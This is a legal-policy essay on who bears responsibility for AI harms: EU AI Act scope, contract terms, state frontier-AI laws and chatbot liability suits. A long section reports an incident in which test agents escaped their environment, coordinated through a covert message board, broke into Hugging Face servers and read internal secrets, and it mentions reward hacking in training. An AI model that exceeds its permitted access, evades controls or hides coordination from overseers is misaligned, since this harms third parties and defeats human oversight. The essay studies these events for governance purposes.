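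Engler conceded that the transfer would probably make malicious use slightly worse, since more copies of the model would circulate, but argued that no rule for models could prevent such use anyway. That argument was easier to accept in 2022 than it is now, because today's strongest models can break into well-defended networks, and a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can at least refuse requests and close accounts. For hiring software, an integrator that wants full access can choose an open-weight model. Developers of the most capable models could keep the weights private and still meet much of Engler's concern by offering free testing and more detailed results to integrators with a high-risk purpose.

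For the recruitment chatbot, the best division of duties is close to the Act's. The developer should test the model for common kinds of bias and publish the results, the Lyon company should test the scoring feature before selling it, and the agencies should monitor whom they reject. The company's test is the most important, because the company chose to score people and can still drop the feature. However, the Act's duty to test will take effect about a year too late for people applying through the chatbot today.

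### Passing responsibility on by contract

Businesses also divide responsibility among themselves by contract, and a large developer usually writes the terms. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use for individuals outside Europe made users responsible for checking an answer's accuracy before relying on it. They also barred users from using answers about a person to make certain decisions, including employment decisions, and generally limited OpenAI's liability to $100 or a year's fees, whichever was higher. Its October 2025 usage policies, which also apply to businesses, forbid automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review.

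The Lyon company can copy that condition into its own contracts with the agencies. The last person in the chain may then be a recruiter who looks at 200 scores a day and clicks "approve". Everyone above the recruiter can say that a human reviewed the decision. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they have little control over.

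Contracts can also shift the cost of regulation. Orrick advises developers to make customers report their modifications, allow audits, pay for updated documents, and reimburse any fine that results from the customer's breach. The reporting is useful because the Act doesn't require it. Reimbursement makes less sense when the customer has six employees. A fine of 3% of a large developer's turnover would bankrupt the Lyon company, and the developer would recover almost none of the fine. A company that small can seldom negotiate better terms, and EU law on unfair contract terms mainly protects consumers.

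Some of these conditions are fair. A developer can't check every answer, and an agency that lies about how it uses a chatbot should bear the consequences. A ban on automated hiring decisions also gives the developer grounds to close an account. A contract doesn't release a provider from its duties to the Commission, which can fine the provider regardless of what its customers have signed.

The Act does, however, let a provider avoid one duty through its terms. When someone turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it clearly stated that nobody may put the system to a high-risk use. If an agency made the Lyon company's original chatbot rank applicants, a sentence in the company's terms could leave the agency with a provider's duties but without the information it needs to fulfil them. The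 model's developer would still have to document the model, but that documentation wouldn't describe the chatbot.

The exception is reasonable for a company that can't know what its customers do, but too generous to one that hosts the system, keeps logs and earns money from the forbidden use. Requests to score named job applicants are easy to find in a log, and a provider that relies on its ban to qualify for the exception should have to look for them.

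## Regulating a developer before anything is sold

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into the model-hosting website Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agents internally, so no customer was involved, and most of them ran on a research model that the company never meant to release. Many of a developer's legal duties begin when it puts a product on the market. A law that applies only from that point may not cover the model that did most of the damage.

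### The break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in an environment that was supposed to be closed, and left out the safeguards it uses in its products so the results would show the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the incident to a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which customers could already use with safeguards.

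The agents reached the internet on 8 July and shared what they found on an improvised message board. They broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack, according to an investigation by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, cited in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

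The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things," according to Fortune (2026).

The agents did considerable damage anyway. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories and some internal data and credentials. They also broke into an application run by another company's customer and stored files in somebody's account at a third service. Inside OpenAI they read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. In September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident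 and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still described the break-in as the most severe activity of this kind that the company had found from its models.

### How the two companies matched their records

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in their own network.

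On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored at the third service. The two companies then compared their findings, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after noticing that an attacker had them. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

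This is a rare case of successful attribution without a transaction. It worked much as a bank investigation does, because two organisations had kept records of the same events. The attribution took nine days from the first break-in, and it also depended on OpenAI being willing to search its own systems and admit what it found. A developer that kept poor logs or stayed quiet could have left Hugging Face looking for a human hacker.

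### The warnings that OpenAI missed

An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, and saw agents reach the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test. The on-call staff decided the test could continue.

On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, the security team opened an incident, removed the access the agents had gained and tightened the controls. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later. The leaders of the response didn't know how significant the message board was, even though colleagues had seen one in May.

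Some of the causes predated the test. During training, models sometimes received a reward after exploiting their environment to finish a task, which can teach them to do it again. OpenAI's technical report also concludes that the safeguards on its commercial products would have identified the activity as unsafe. OpenAI was therefore monitoring its customers' use of a weaker system more closely than its own tests of a stronger one.

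The Alabama attorney general's office has subpoenaed OpenAI, and officials in other states have asked the company to preserve documents. They can investigate because there is a victim. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, outsiders might have had no reason to ask questions.

Product law usually leaves a manufacturer's workshop to other rules, such as those on workplace safety, because a faulty lift can't cause damage outside the factory before it is sold. Companies in some industries have less freedom before a sale. A drug company, for example, needs permission to test a new medicine on people, because the test itself can hurt them.

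### Does the AI Act cover a model that stays in-house?

Internal deployment means a developer makes a model or system available only within its own organisation. It can last for months before a release, or for the model's whole life. OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 for six months before the public did (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Staff can use such a model to write code, review security or train its successor.

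The AI Act doesn't mention internal deployment by name. Whether the Act covers it depends on several phrases in Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, and on the definitions in Article 3.

Article 2 covers providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. A company does this when it first supplies the model for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity. On an ordinary reading, a developer that gives a model only to its own employees hasn't supplied it to a market.

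According to Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines go further and list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market, alongside routes such as an API or an app. The internal processes must be essential for providing a product or service to others, or affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes much of a chatbot's code could meet that condition even if no customer ever prompts it. OpenAI's research model is a harder case because only a few employees used it, and only for research.

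**Putting into service and own use.** The Act also applies when a provider puts an AI system into service, which means supplying it for first use to a deployer or for the provider's "own use in the Union". Pistillo argues that this covers a company that makes a system available to its own staff. If an American developer gave an internal coding agent to engineers in Dublin, it would have put the system into service there. Article 2 also extends the Act to deployers located in the EU, which could include the developer's European office.

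But this route creates few useful duties. The Act's requirements for systems depend mainly on what the system is used for, and writing software isn't a high-risk use. The duties to assess systemic risk and report serious incidents fall on the provider of a model, and Article 2 doesn't provide for putting a model into service.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes a way to apply the Act to models that a company uses only internally. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system that is on the market or in service. Most internal uses require building the model into a system, since a model alone can't browse files or run programs. On this reading, a company that put the system into service for its staff would also have placed the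 model on the market.

The best reply to Apollo's argument is in the same recital, which exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The argument therefore works for a model that helps build what the company sells, but is much weaker for one that a few researchers are studying.

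The Act also applies to foreign providers and deployers when people use a system's output in the EU. If engineers in California run an internal system and send its code to colleagues in Dublin, this clause might apply. It is a weak basis for dealing with a break-in, because Recital 22 refers to output that is intended for use in the EU, and OpenAI didn't intend its agents to send commands to anyone's servers. The clause also covers systems rather than models, as the own-use clause does.

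**Research and testing.** Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model or system before it reaches the market or goes into service. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

Apollo reads the second exemption narrowly. The Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product, and EU chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction, ties scientific research to controlled conditions and a laboratory scale. On this reading, the exemption would cover a model built to study how neural networks work, but not one that helps develop a future chatbot, even if only researchers use it. OpenAI trained its research model to be more persistent and better at working with other agents, and a regulator could argue that the company wants both qualities in its products.

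The testing exemption is harder to overcome, because OpenAI was testing a model it hadn't released. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such tests as trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI had planned a laboratory test, even though it went wrong and reached Hugging Face's servers.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act just because they keep it in-house. The warning is right for a finished model that employees rely on to build products. But the exemption probably applies to a research model under test, so the Act is weakest where OpenAI's own controls failed.

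### What the Commission says

The Commission hasn't treated this gap as an obstacle. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Constantin reports that the first requests to providers of the most advanced models asked, among other things, whether those models run in environments they can't break out of, which is a question about what happens before a release. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

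The Commission may be able to avoid the question in OpenAI's case because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. Signatories to the code of practice are expected to assess and reduce a covered model's risks throughout its life, including during development. GPT-5.6 Sol agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data into a public dataset, so an investigation of that model could give the AI Office much of the information it wants about the unreleased one. This approach wouldn't help in a future case if every agent ran on a research model.

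Reporting has been uneven. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, according to Euractiv. It also filed a report after its agents had used a wiki in Graz as a message board, Cornelißen writes. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesman saying that OpenAI had sent no formal report about a separate attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident must be. That uncertainty gives a company a reason to wait, and so does any doubt about whether the Act covers the model.

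### Making the company the thing that is regulated

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), policy analyst Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a way to avoid such questions. They argue that rules against the gravest risks of frontier AI should apply to the large companies that develop it, not to particular models or uses.

Rules on how AI is used come too late to prevent the theft of model weights or a model's escape during testing, and they put the burden on thousands of customers who can't see how the developer works. Rules on models need a test for which models are covered, usually the amount of compute used in training, and that test becomes outdated as methods improve. They also encourage officials to examine one finished model at a time, though much of the danger may lie in how a company protects its secrets, what it lets its systems do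 internally and how it responds when something goes wrong. A company has to manage these continuously, whichever model it is working on.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that the law could identify the companies to regulate by their spending on AI research and development, for example 1 billion dollars a year. They compare this approach with financial regulation. Bank supervisors examine whether the bank as a whole has enough capital and competent controls, rather than approving each loan, so they can do their work even in a week when the bank makes no loans.

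The Hugging Face incident fits this approach well. Two models took part, and a third, unreleased model gained administrator access inside OpenAI in a separate test. All three used the same infrastructure. An official who examined each model alone would have missed the message board that let the models build on each other's work. The official would also have missed that one team knew about it while another was deciding whether to restart the tests.

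Small companies are the main problem for a spending threshold. If training keeps getting cheaper at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a small company could match a current frontier model in two years while spending far less than the threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2024 that the final training run for its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments.

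A spending test could cover a carmaker that spends billions on self-driving software and has no interest in general-purpose models. A developer could also try to avoid the test by splitting its work among subsidiaries or disputing which salaries count as AI research. These problems are familiar from tax and banking law, and legislators can solve most of them by counting affiliates together and adding a test of what the company builds. There is no equally simple way to cover a small developer that builds a capable model while spending too little to meet the test. The better argument for company-level rules is that new capabilities usually appear first at the companies that spend the most, which gives everyone else some time to prepare.

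### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act combine the two approaches. They cover developers that train frontier models, and most of the duties depend on the size of the company. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
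|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates | Large frontier developers, with a similar revenue test |
| Must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework and information about new models |
| Must report incidents | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
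| Reports go to | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

Under SB 53, the framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic capabilities, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. A company that doesn't follow its published framework violates the law. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties, which include reporting incidents and publishing basic information when they release a model.

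SB 53 sets requirements for internal deployment that apply whether or not a developer sells anything. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months.

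The incident rules are much narrower. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer must report harm from such a catastrophe, and any loss of control or theft of model weights that injures or kills somebody. It must also report when a model deceives the developer to escape its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

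The Hugging Face break-in caused no known injuries, so only the provision on deception could apply. OpenAI had designed its test to provoke hacking but not escape, which supports a duty to report the break-in. The company could reply that hidden messages between agents weren't aimed at deceiving OpenAI, or that the risk of a catastrophe was no higher than before. And if the research model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, it wasn't a frontier model under the law. A legislator could remove most of this doubt by requiring a report whenever a model under test gains access to an outside system without permission, even if nobody is hurt.

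The revenue test indirectly makes regulation depend on sales. In 2025, investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at about $32 billion although it had no product. A company like this could train a frontier model and use it internally for years without meeting the $500 million revenue test. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it much sooner.

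The penalties are small for companies of this size, since one million dollars is less than 1% of what a training run of 10^26 operations might cost. SB 53's protections for employees may do more. Large developers must provide an anonymous way to report dangers and may not retaliate against safety staff who warn the authorities. When a company uses a model only internally, there is no other party to a transaction who could complain, so its employees may be the only people who could report a problem.

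The federal government has tried to limit state laws of this kind. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to recommend a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so developers still have to comply unless Congress or a court decides otherwise. A single national law would spare them two regulators and two deadlines for the same incident, but if it applied only to models on the market, it would remove the American rules that come closest to covering what happened in July.

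### Who inside the company can stop a test

Someone within a company has to carry out the duties placed on it. Commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, covers how companies assign this responsibility. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must define four responsibilities and describe in their safety frameworks who holds them.

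| Responsibility | What the holder does | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk oversight | Supervises how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board |
| Risk ownership | Manages the risks from a model and the response to incidents | The head of research or of product |
| Support and monitoring | Helps the risk owners and checks their work | A chief risk officer who doesn't run research or products |
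| Risk assurance | Tells the board whether the whole arrangement works | Internal audit, with outside experts where needed |

The roles come from other dangerous industries and from banking, where the person who profits from taking a risk shouldn't be the only one who measures it. The commitment also requires the company to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, computing power and information, and to promote a culture in which employees take a balanced approach to risk.

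In OpenAI's case, the shortage was of information. The team that saw the message board in May didn't convey its significance to the people who ran the response in July. On 27 June, on-call staff decided to let the test continue. An employee in that position may be under pressure to keep things running, know little about AI alignment and be unsure who would support stopping an important experiment. Blaming that employee afterwards would create another "moral crumple zone".

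Besides the four job titles, the company needed a rule that any unapproved internet access stops a test until a named executive allows it to restart. An executive would then have learned of the late May observation about six weeks before the break-in, and the person responsible for monitoring could have asked in July whether the earlier problem was connected.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversaw the review that OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July. Commitment 8 describes this kind of oversight, but a committee can't prevent a problem that it learns about only after the problem becomes public.

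In practice, Commitment 8 is more likely than the rest of the Act's rules for models to affect unreleased ones, because a company can't easily have a chief risk officer only for its released models. If it appoints competent people because the Act covers some of its work, they will probably watch its research as well, whatever a court decides about the testing exemption.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

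In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed much stronger controls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers of frontier models would have to assess their risks and submit to outside testing. Evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a training run that it considered too dangerous. A company with a model much stronger than its predecessor would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

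These controls resemble a licence, although a developer wouldn't necessarily need permission for every run. The waiting period is more like the one in American merger law, which requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and generally wait 30 days so that officials have time to object. Amodei's version would apply this idea to internal use, where there is no buyer or contract to alert anybody.

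This summer's events suggest how long such a wait would need to be. An agent left the first note asking other agents for help on 12 May, and OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, 69 days later. That is within the proposed range, but OpenAI did so only because Hugging Face had announced a break-in and an alert had gone off. A 90-day wait would achieve little unless somebody examined the model during that time and could delay its use if the results were bad.

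Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, who also objected to the lower compute threshold that Anthropic recommends, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry shapes the rules, or the officials who apply them, for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because Amodei runs one of the companies concerned, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed his earlier call to slow down. A company with thousands of employees can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators much more easily than a start-up can. If officials had to approve training runs, an established developer would also know those officials better than a start-up would.

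The waiting period fits the charge less well. It would hurt the leading companies most, because a competitor three months behind could use the time to catch up. Legislators could test the rest of the plan by looking at which developers it burdens. If small developers are exempt until they approach the frontier, and officials who don't depend on the industry's advice set the thresholds, Anthropic would find it hard to use the law against start-ups. If every developer above a low compute threshold needed the same paperwork, Sacks would have a much better case.

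Capture could also happen after the law passes. Evaluators who work inside a company every day may come to share its view of what is normal, particularly if they hope to work there later. The company may also control what they can see. METR and Redwood Research were able to investigate the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI agreed, and Jackson and Ford found the limits of that investigation more alarming than its results. A law like the one Amodei proposes could give evaluators a right to the logs and have a public body pay them.

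## Liability when generated output causes harm

Fines under California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act go to the state, so someone injured by a chatbot usually has to sue for compensation. Suppose a woman with epilepsy asks a general-purpose chatbot how to stop taking her anti-seizure medicine. The chatbot writes her a week-by-week schedule that is far too fast. She follows it, has a seizure on the stairs and breaks her hip. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a similar allegation from the parents of a woman who died this year.

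Attribution is easy here because the chat history records which chatbot service the user consulted, what she typed and what it answered. Whether the company owes her anything depends on the kind of claim she brings.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a person harmed by generated output must prove that the company she is suing owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused an injury of a foreseeable kind.

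A duty of care is easiest to establish when a chatbot has a narrow purpose. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after the chatbot on its website misstated the airline's refund rules. The airline had good reason to expect customers to rely on the chatbot's answers about those rules. But the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can argue that it never offered to act as a doctor, for example, and that it told users to check important answers.

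OpenAI made a similar argument about foreseeability when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It said that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument is weaker when the person at risk is the user. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, about 1.2 million people out of 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. It couldn't have named them in advance, but negligence law generally requires only that harm of this kind was foreseeable.

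Judging whether the company took enough care is harder. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. Suppose better safeguards for questions about stopping medicines would cost $2 million a year and prevent five injuries costing $1 million each. A company that went without them would look careless. But a general-purpose model answers questions on thousands of risky subjects, and the developer had to choose which to safeguard before anyone was hurt. The court sees only the subject that led to the accident. This defense is weaker for common subjects such as medicines, because a developer with logs can count how often people ask about them.

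The usual test of causation is whether the injury would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. Nobody can rerun the woman's life without the chatbot, so experts would compare risks. If R₁ is the risk of a serious seizure on the chatbot's schedule and R₀ the risk without it, the probability that the schedule caused her seizure is roughly

(R₁ − R₀) / R₁

If 6% of patients have a serious seizure on the chatbot's schedule and 2% on a doctor's, the result is 67%. Civil courts generally require more than 50%, so she would win on this point. If the doctor's schedule carried a 4% risk, the result would be 33% and she would lose, even though the chatbot had raised her risk by half.

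The company could also dispute what she would have done without the bad schedule. If she would have stopped the medicine overnight, with a 10% risk, the schedule made her safer. A Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT's health advice for a delay in treatment faces the same difficulty, because he will have to show that he would otherwise have seen a doctor sooner. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that he waited until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

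California requires only that the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, not its only cause, so the woman's own prompt wouldn't automatically excuse the company. If she ignored a clear warning or falsely told the chatbot that her doctor had approved the plan, a jury could reduce her award.

### When a chatbot counts as a product

Strict product liability removes the need to prove carelessness. The woman would instead have to prove that the chatbot is a product, that it was defective and that the defect injured her.

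American courts have been reluctant to treat advice as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating poisonous ones. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check their accuracy. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like instruments. A medication schedule from a chatbot resembles a book in that it conveys information in words, but it also resembles a chart in that a user may follow it directly.

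The leading ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The company argued that its app was a service, which McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe as the prevailing theory of software. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app," according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

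Under this rule, the woman with epilepsy couldn't sue over the false statement in the schedule itself, but she could argue that the company had designed its chatbot to answer confidently without asking about her diagnosis. A good lawyer can probably redescribe most bad answers as design flaws, so the line between design and expression is less firm than it seems.

The ruling also kept Google in the case, even though Character.AI ran the app. The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group involved in the suit, says this was because Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the dangers. The parties settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so neither a jury nor an appeals court tested Conway's reasoning.

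*Raine v. OpenAI* may go further. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents allege that ChatGPT had become his "suicide coach." Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls it the first suit of its kind against OpenAI. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) combines product claims with negligence and wrongful death. The parents' allegation that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm also bears on foreseeability.

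*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) summarises one of the parents' arguments, that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. Under another test in California law, once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused an injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This helps plaintiffs because the maker holds most of the evidence. But a chatbot's benefits include the translations and tax questions it handles well, so much depends on whether the court weighs the whole chatbot or only the missing safeguard.

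OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam had violated ChatGPT's terms of use and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The terms may not help OpenAI much if it could foresee that teenagers would break them. In February 2026 the court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Raine's case among them. The families were still pursuing their claims there at the start of this month, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

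In April, a federal judge also refused to dismiss or pause a related suit claiming that ChatGPT contributed to a man killing his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

### False statements about other people

Publisher liability is of little help to the injured woman, since the company could rely on the mushroom case. It is more useful to somebody whose reputation a chatbot has damaged. A plaintiff in a defamation case must generally prove that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement to a third person and was at fault. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

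This standard assumes that a person chose the words. A chatbot generates its words in response to a prompt its developer has never seen, and often no employee knows about the statement until the victim complains.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as an embezzler. The journalist didn't believe it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would have taken the answer as fact, and that OpenAI's work on reducing errors showed it hadn't been negligent. The ruling shouldn't be read as a general rule that a warning is enough, because companies sell chatbots as sources of information, and a reader who can't check the original document may have good reason to believe the answer.

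The activist Robby Starbuck has got further against Google. He complained in 2023 about false statements, and his suit lists 22 later outputs that accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. In July, Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the suit in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The Delaware judge distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia court had ruled after both sides exchanged evidence, including evidence about the warnings. Starbuck also says he notified Google's legal department before the chatbot produced the 22 outputs. If he can prove the people responsible knew about the falsehoods and did nothing, he won't need to show that anyone intended the original answers.

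Some of Starbuck's other evidence is weaker. He relies on the chatbot's own statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he can't call the chatbot a habitual liar and then believe it on this point. Adams let the allegation stand because Delaware plaintiffs need only a conceivable claim at this stage, so the ruling is little indication of who will win. Starbuck dropped a similar case against Meta, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

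### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protects American websites from liability for what their users post. A company can't be treated as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider." The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

The dispute is over who creates a chatbot's answer. Jess Miers, a lawyer then at an industry group, argued that the output depends entirely on the user's instructions, so the user should be responsible (GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*). This is plausible when a user pastes in a libel and asks for better grammar, but much less so for the woman with epilepsy, who asked a question and received a schedule she couldn't have written. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*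 (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh discusses why Section 230 doesn't protect such content, and Google didn't rely on it in its motion against Starbuck. Other cases fall in between because the user and the model both shape the answer. *Reason* quotes law professor Eric Goldman's suggestion that courts might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators."

The rulings so far depend on what the AI did. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* reports that a federal court in California kept the protection for a website that used generative AI to moderate posts, but the same court found that AI which rewrites or improves advertisements might fall outside it. *Bouck v. Meta*, from March, concerned the output of Meta's own advertising tools. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter warn that platforms could lose the protection for such advertisements if other courts also treat them as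 the platforms' own creations.

Companies are also finding it harder to use Section 230 to end a case early. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) notes a growing reluctance to apply it to generative AI at the dismissal stage. In August a federal appeals court held that the section is a defence against liability, not an immunity from suit. Techdirt's *Section 230 stories* criticises the ruling, arguing that the law was valuable mainly because it ended weak cases before they became expensive. Early dismissal matters most to small websites. A large AI company can afford to defend a case, and an injured user may need the company's internal records to prove a claim.

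Free speech under the First Amendment is a separate defence. In *Garcia*, Conway said she wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. In the Florida State University case, a widow argues that OpenAI can't use free speech to defend its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A chatbot's answer can reasonably count as speech for some purposes, such as challenging a government ban on political opinions, without exempting its maker from product safety rules.

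| Case | Alleged harm | How the court has treated the output | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Suicide of a 14-year-old | App is a product as regards its design; speech question left open | Settled in January 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Suicide of a 16-year-old | Not finally decided | Pending with other cases |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | False claim of embezzlement | A statement, judged by ordinary defamation rules | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
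| *Starbuck v. Google* | False claims of serious crimes | A statement, judged by ordinary defamation rules | Google lost its motion to dismiss in July 2026 |

None of these courts has treated the output as the user's content, so Section 230 is a poor defence for text the model writes itself. The Supreme Court has not settled the point.

State attorneys general can avoid much of the causation problem by suing over misleading claims. Consumer protection laws often let a state penalise such claims without proving that a particular answer injured a particular person. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly alleging that the company made unfounded claims about safety. But a penalty paid to a state wouldn't cover an injured person's hospital bill.

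### Criminal law

A prosecutor has to prove more than a civil plaintiff does, and must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. In Germany the prosecutor also needs a human defendant, because companies can't commit crimes. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) worked with prosecutors to apply German law to cases where a user generates sexual images of children. The user is normally the main offender. The person legally responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding the crime, but only if they acted with intent, which can include knowingly accepting that the crime will happen. Relevant facts include how well the provider moderates content, what the model is for, and whether the service helps users share the images.

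Open-ended use makes a developer's intent hard to prove, because the developer of a general image model can point to millions of lawful pictures. Proving it becomes easier once someone at the company has seen specific reports of abuse and left the feature running.

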